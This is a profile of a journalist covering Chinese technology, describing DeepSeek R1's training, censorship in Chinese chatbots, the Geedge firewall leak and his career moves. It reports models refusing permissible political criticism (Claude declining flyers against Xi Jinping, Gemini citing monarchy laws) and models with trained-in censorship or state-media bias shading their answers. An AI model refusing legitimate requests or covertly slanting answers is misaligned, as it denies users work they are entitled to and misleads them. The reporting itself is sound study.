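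Some families use the likenesses to deceive relatives. The Week's *Why deepfakes of dead loved ones are big business in China* describes video calls to elderly people who may not know that the person on the screen has died. The defence is that Chinese families often tell "necessary" lies to spare old people distress. That explains why a family might arrange such a call, but the person deceived has no say in it and loses the chance to mourn.

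A broader defence is that a likeness is a more elaborate version of the portraits already used in Chinese mourning customs. Many Chinese people talk to the dead at funerals, at their tombs or in front of a portrait at home, and tell them what has happened since they died. The comparison works for Sun, whose replica mostly stays silent while he talks. It works less well when the likeness answers questions about events after the person's death, because the language model has to make up the reply.

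Yang told NPR that no law yet defined what these companies could do, and that rules could come "very soon" if the business kept growing. Nearly two years later, China's April 2026 measures on AI companions addressed one related danger, emotional dependence.

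## DeepSeek, exported censorship and the Made in China newsletter at WIRED, since 2024

WIRED announced Yang's hiring on August 15, 2024. *Wired hires four new editorial staffers* (Roush, 2024) reprinted the memo in which Katie Drummond, the magazine's global editorial director, told staff that he was joining the business desk as "a senior writer covering China". He stayed in New York and continued to cover much the same subjects. Five months later, DeepSeek, one of the companies on his beat, became world news.

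### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The company trained it largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempted each problem several times, software scored the attempts, and training made the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power could run a copy.

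DeepSeek's R1 drew attention because it was a good, cheap model from China. Although the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* credited an R1 model with beating OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues report in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that a million tokens of output cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1. By January 27, US stocks were falling, and Fortune had published *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025), a profile of Liang Wenfeng, whose AI company had begun as a hobby.

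Yang's article *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* came out slightly before the panic over DeepSeek. It was online by January 25, when the University of Technology Sydney (2025) linked to it. There is little record of his findings outside WIRED. He discussed the company on the radio station KCRW, whose two-sentence summary, *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry*, attributes the claim that R1 is efficient to DeepSeek. The summary also says that the company's rise improves China's position in AI, but doesn't attribute that judgment to Yang.

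According to ChinaTalk, Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything, so DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy and could put basic technology ahead of products. It hired mainly recent graduates and PhD students. In Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025), Liang says that the best people come to solve "the world's hardest problems". This helps explain how a little-known company could attempt a model like R1, but it doesn't show that R1 was cheap to develop. The low price doesn't show that either, since a company with a rich owner can afford thin margins or losses.

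R1 is long out of date. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were Chinese, though some months behind the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models at the start of that month, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Censorship has not prevented this progress. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that when Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in 2023, many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back.

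### The two layers of DeepSeek's censorship

Yang also examined what R1 would not discuss. Users of DeepSeek's app had noticed that answers sometimes vanished. Fortune (2025) reported that when R1 was asked about the suppression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, it typed out paragraphs about human rights violations, and then a stock message suggesting another topic replaced them. R1 would hardly have written those paragraphs if it had learned to avoid the subject, so the service filter, which is outside the model, removed them.

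WIRED's investigation found a second layer of censorship inside the model. Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, summarizes the evidence. WIRED ran a copy of the model outside DeepSeek's service, without the company's filter, and read its written reasoning. The reasoning included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution and to concentrate on the "positive" aspects of the Communist Party. The model must have learned to do this in training. The 2022 tests of ERNIE-ViLG could not check for this layer because they had to go through the filter.

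The censorship trained into the model was less reliable than the filter. Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in smaller models derived from R1 than in the service hosted in China. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* collects examples of deleted answers, refusals and official positions presented as fact. The deletions come from the filter, the official positions most likely come from the model, and the refusals could come from either. The official positions are the hardest for a reader to recognize as censorship, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

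Ablove and colleagues later studied the service filter more systematically. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, they tested DeepSeek, Baidu's chat service, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every version five times on every service. They then worked out whether the service had rejected the question before the model answered, interfered during the chatbot's web search, or withdrawn the answer. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each rejected the same questions from run to run. The services were much less consistent about withdrawing answers, and sometimes removed one that the model had almost finished.

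This fits the vanishing paragraphs that Fortune saw, and the researchers explain why they occur. Companies add a filter because even a model trained to avoid forbidden material sometimes produces it in reply to a harmless-looking question, and Chinese law still holds the company responsible. A chatbot sends its answer piece by piece, so a filter that checks the text as it arrives can act only after the user has seen some of it. Waiting for the whole answer would make the service slow.

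The study supports WIRED's account of the first layer and extends it to four other companies. It provides much less evidence about the second, because the researchers deliberately studied blocking outside the model and used DeepSeek V3, R1's predecessor.

Research on American models makes the second layer harder to interpret. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment from the Nature paper on state media and AI. The researchers took Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic.

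The researchers couldn't repeat this with commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 84 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. If language had no effect, the figure would be about half. Chinese and English texts differ in many ways besides the share of state media, so the comparison can't show that state media caused the difference. The Llama experiment does show that state-scripted news is enough to produce such an effect.

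Researchers at Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models, including at least one from DeepSeek, to write political criticism such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so developers can avoid this pattern. Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

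A Beijing-friendly answer from a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that its developer trained it to give one. R1's reminder to itself looks more deliberate. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro also cited local laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and Google had no obvious reason to train it to protect those kings. WIRED's finding that R1 had trained-in censorship holds up, but R1's behaviour alone can't show how much of it DeepSeek intended.

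### Geedge Networks

In September 2025, Yang reported on a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Beijing company selling equipment that can censor a whole country's internet. Fang Binxing founded the company in 2018. He is often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's national system for blocking websites. Internet providers install Geedge's hardware in their data centres, where it inspects passing traffic and applies blocking rules. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), operators can also use the system to shut down internet access, locate individuals and infect their devices with malware.

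The documents leaked in 2024, and a group of newsrooms and human rights organizations spent almost a year on them. Amnesty International USA lists its partners as InterSecLab, Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project, Paper Trail Media, Der Standard, Follow the Money and The Globe and Mail. That list omits WIRED, but *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries* (Peymann) includes it among the outlets that analysed the leak. It is unclear from the two accounts how much of the analysis Yang did. In October he explained the story on PBS, where *Massive leak exposes how China’s Great Firewall is being exported* (Rogin and Corkery, 2025) named Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers.

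Kazakhstan was the first foreign government to buy the system. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region, and in Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. Pakistan already had a national firewall, which the Canadian company Sandvine had supplied in 2018. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces how Geedge's technology replaced Sandvine's. Global Voices adds that Geedge built on the hardware Sandvine had left behind.

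In Myanmar, Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China’s Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* names 13 telecom companies that it considers essential to the system. One of them, Frontiir, which had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain, denied helping with censorship or surveillance. Several others, including Mytel, did not respond to the allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Geedge also did not answer a request for comment on the Pakistani firewall, RNZ (2025) reported.

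InterSecLab, a digital security research group, found that Geedge's staff in China remotely managed systems in other countries. Data about those countries' internet users also reached students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A government that buys the system to control its own internet therefore gives a foreign company, and people linked to a foreign state institution, access to data about its citizens.

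Geedge also tested new tools in China. From 2022, it worked in Xinjiang on Cyber Narrator, a product that maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and the sites they visit. Another feature sends an alert when a chosen person enters a certain area or changes a SIM card. These descriptions come from project documents, which are better evidence of what Geedge was building and testing than of how many people the police have watched with these tools.

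Computer scientists have since found strong evidence for a central part of the story, that the leaked code is genuine and that Geedge exports close relatives of what China uses at home. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built and ran a local copy of the company's main firewall from the code. (Anna Ablove also led the chatbot study.) They found quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads traffic, and used these to identify similar systems within the Great Firewall. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, put the leak at 572 GiB and extracted more than 6.9 million domains from it for censorship research.

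What governments should do about such exports is less clear. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) calls for stricter US export controls. Geedge used some Western technology, including a licensing product from a subsidiary of the French company Thales, though Thales said Geedge's software did not need it to function. But Pakistan complicates the case for controls, because Sandvine left under pressure from US sanctions and Geedge took over with a more capable system. Controls might slow a Chinese supplier that depends on foreign parts, but they can't remove the demand for such systems.

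### Made in China

In August 2025 Yang and Louise Matsakis launched Made in China, WIRED's newsletter on the country. Hickey (2025), who had featured both writers before, interviewed Matsakis for the launch in *Numlock Sunday*. Yang had already written a weekly newsletter, China Report, on his own, while Matsakis had mainly covered Chinese companies that sell to the rest of the world.

According to ChinaFile, Louise Matsakis wrote You May Also Like, an e-commerce newsletter that followed the expansion of China's big technology companies abroad, and had worked at Semafor, NBC News and Rest of World, and in an earlier period at WIRED. An investigation she co-wrote about the fast fashion company Shein won a 2022 award from the Society of Publishers in Asia. Yang had long worked with Chinese-language sources and had reported on AI and censorship. Their subjects overlapped most where Chinese technology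 reaches foreign consumers.

In one story that month, Yang reported that Chinese companies were using AI "virtual human" presenters, built with technology from Baidu and DeepSeek, to sell goods from wet wipes to printers in live video broadcasts. 404 Media carried the story on August 20, 2025, under a headline saying that the virtual presenters were outselling human ones. The virtual presenters worked 24 hours a day, seven days a week, so their higher total sales could come from longer hours, even if a human presenter sold more per hour.

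On February 12, 2026, WIRED published Yang's *A Wave of Unexplained Bot Traffic Is Sweeping the Web*, which the Hoover Institution included in a list of news about Chinese technology. Bots are programs that visit web pages automatically, for example to index them for a search engine or copy text for training AI. As the headline indicates, the story did not settle what caused the traffic.

### The move to The New York Times

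Yang left WIRED in 2026 for the Science desk of The New York Times, starting on September 28. *Wang departs Wired for NY Times in China* (Roush, 2026), which misstates his name in the headline, reprints the memo from the science editor, Bill Wasik. Wasik wanted a reporter dedicated to Chinese science, a subject he thought foreign media had struggled to cover because of language barriers and press restrictions. He also mentioned Yang's 2024 award for journalists under 30 from the American Society of Magazine Editors. Yang was to start in New York and move to one of the paper's Asia bureaus in mid-2027.

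His new beat still includes AI. On October 6 the Times published his story on China's efforts to attract foreign AI researchers, which also ran in The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Over two years, China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, while the Trump administration made it harder for American companies to hire from abroad. Yet for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. If that ratio counts everyone working in each country, it includes many people who moved before either government changed its policy, so any effect of the new visa and grants would show up in it slowly.
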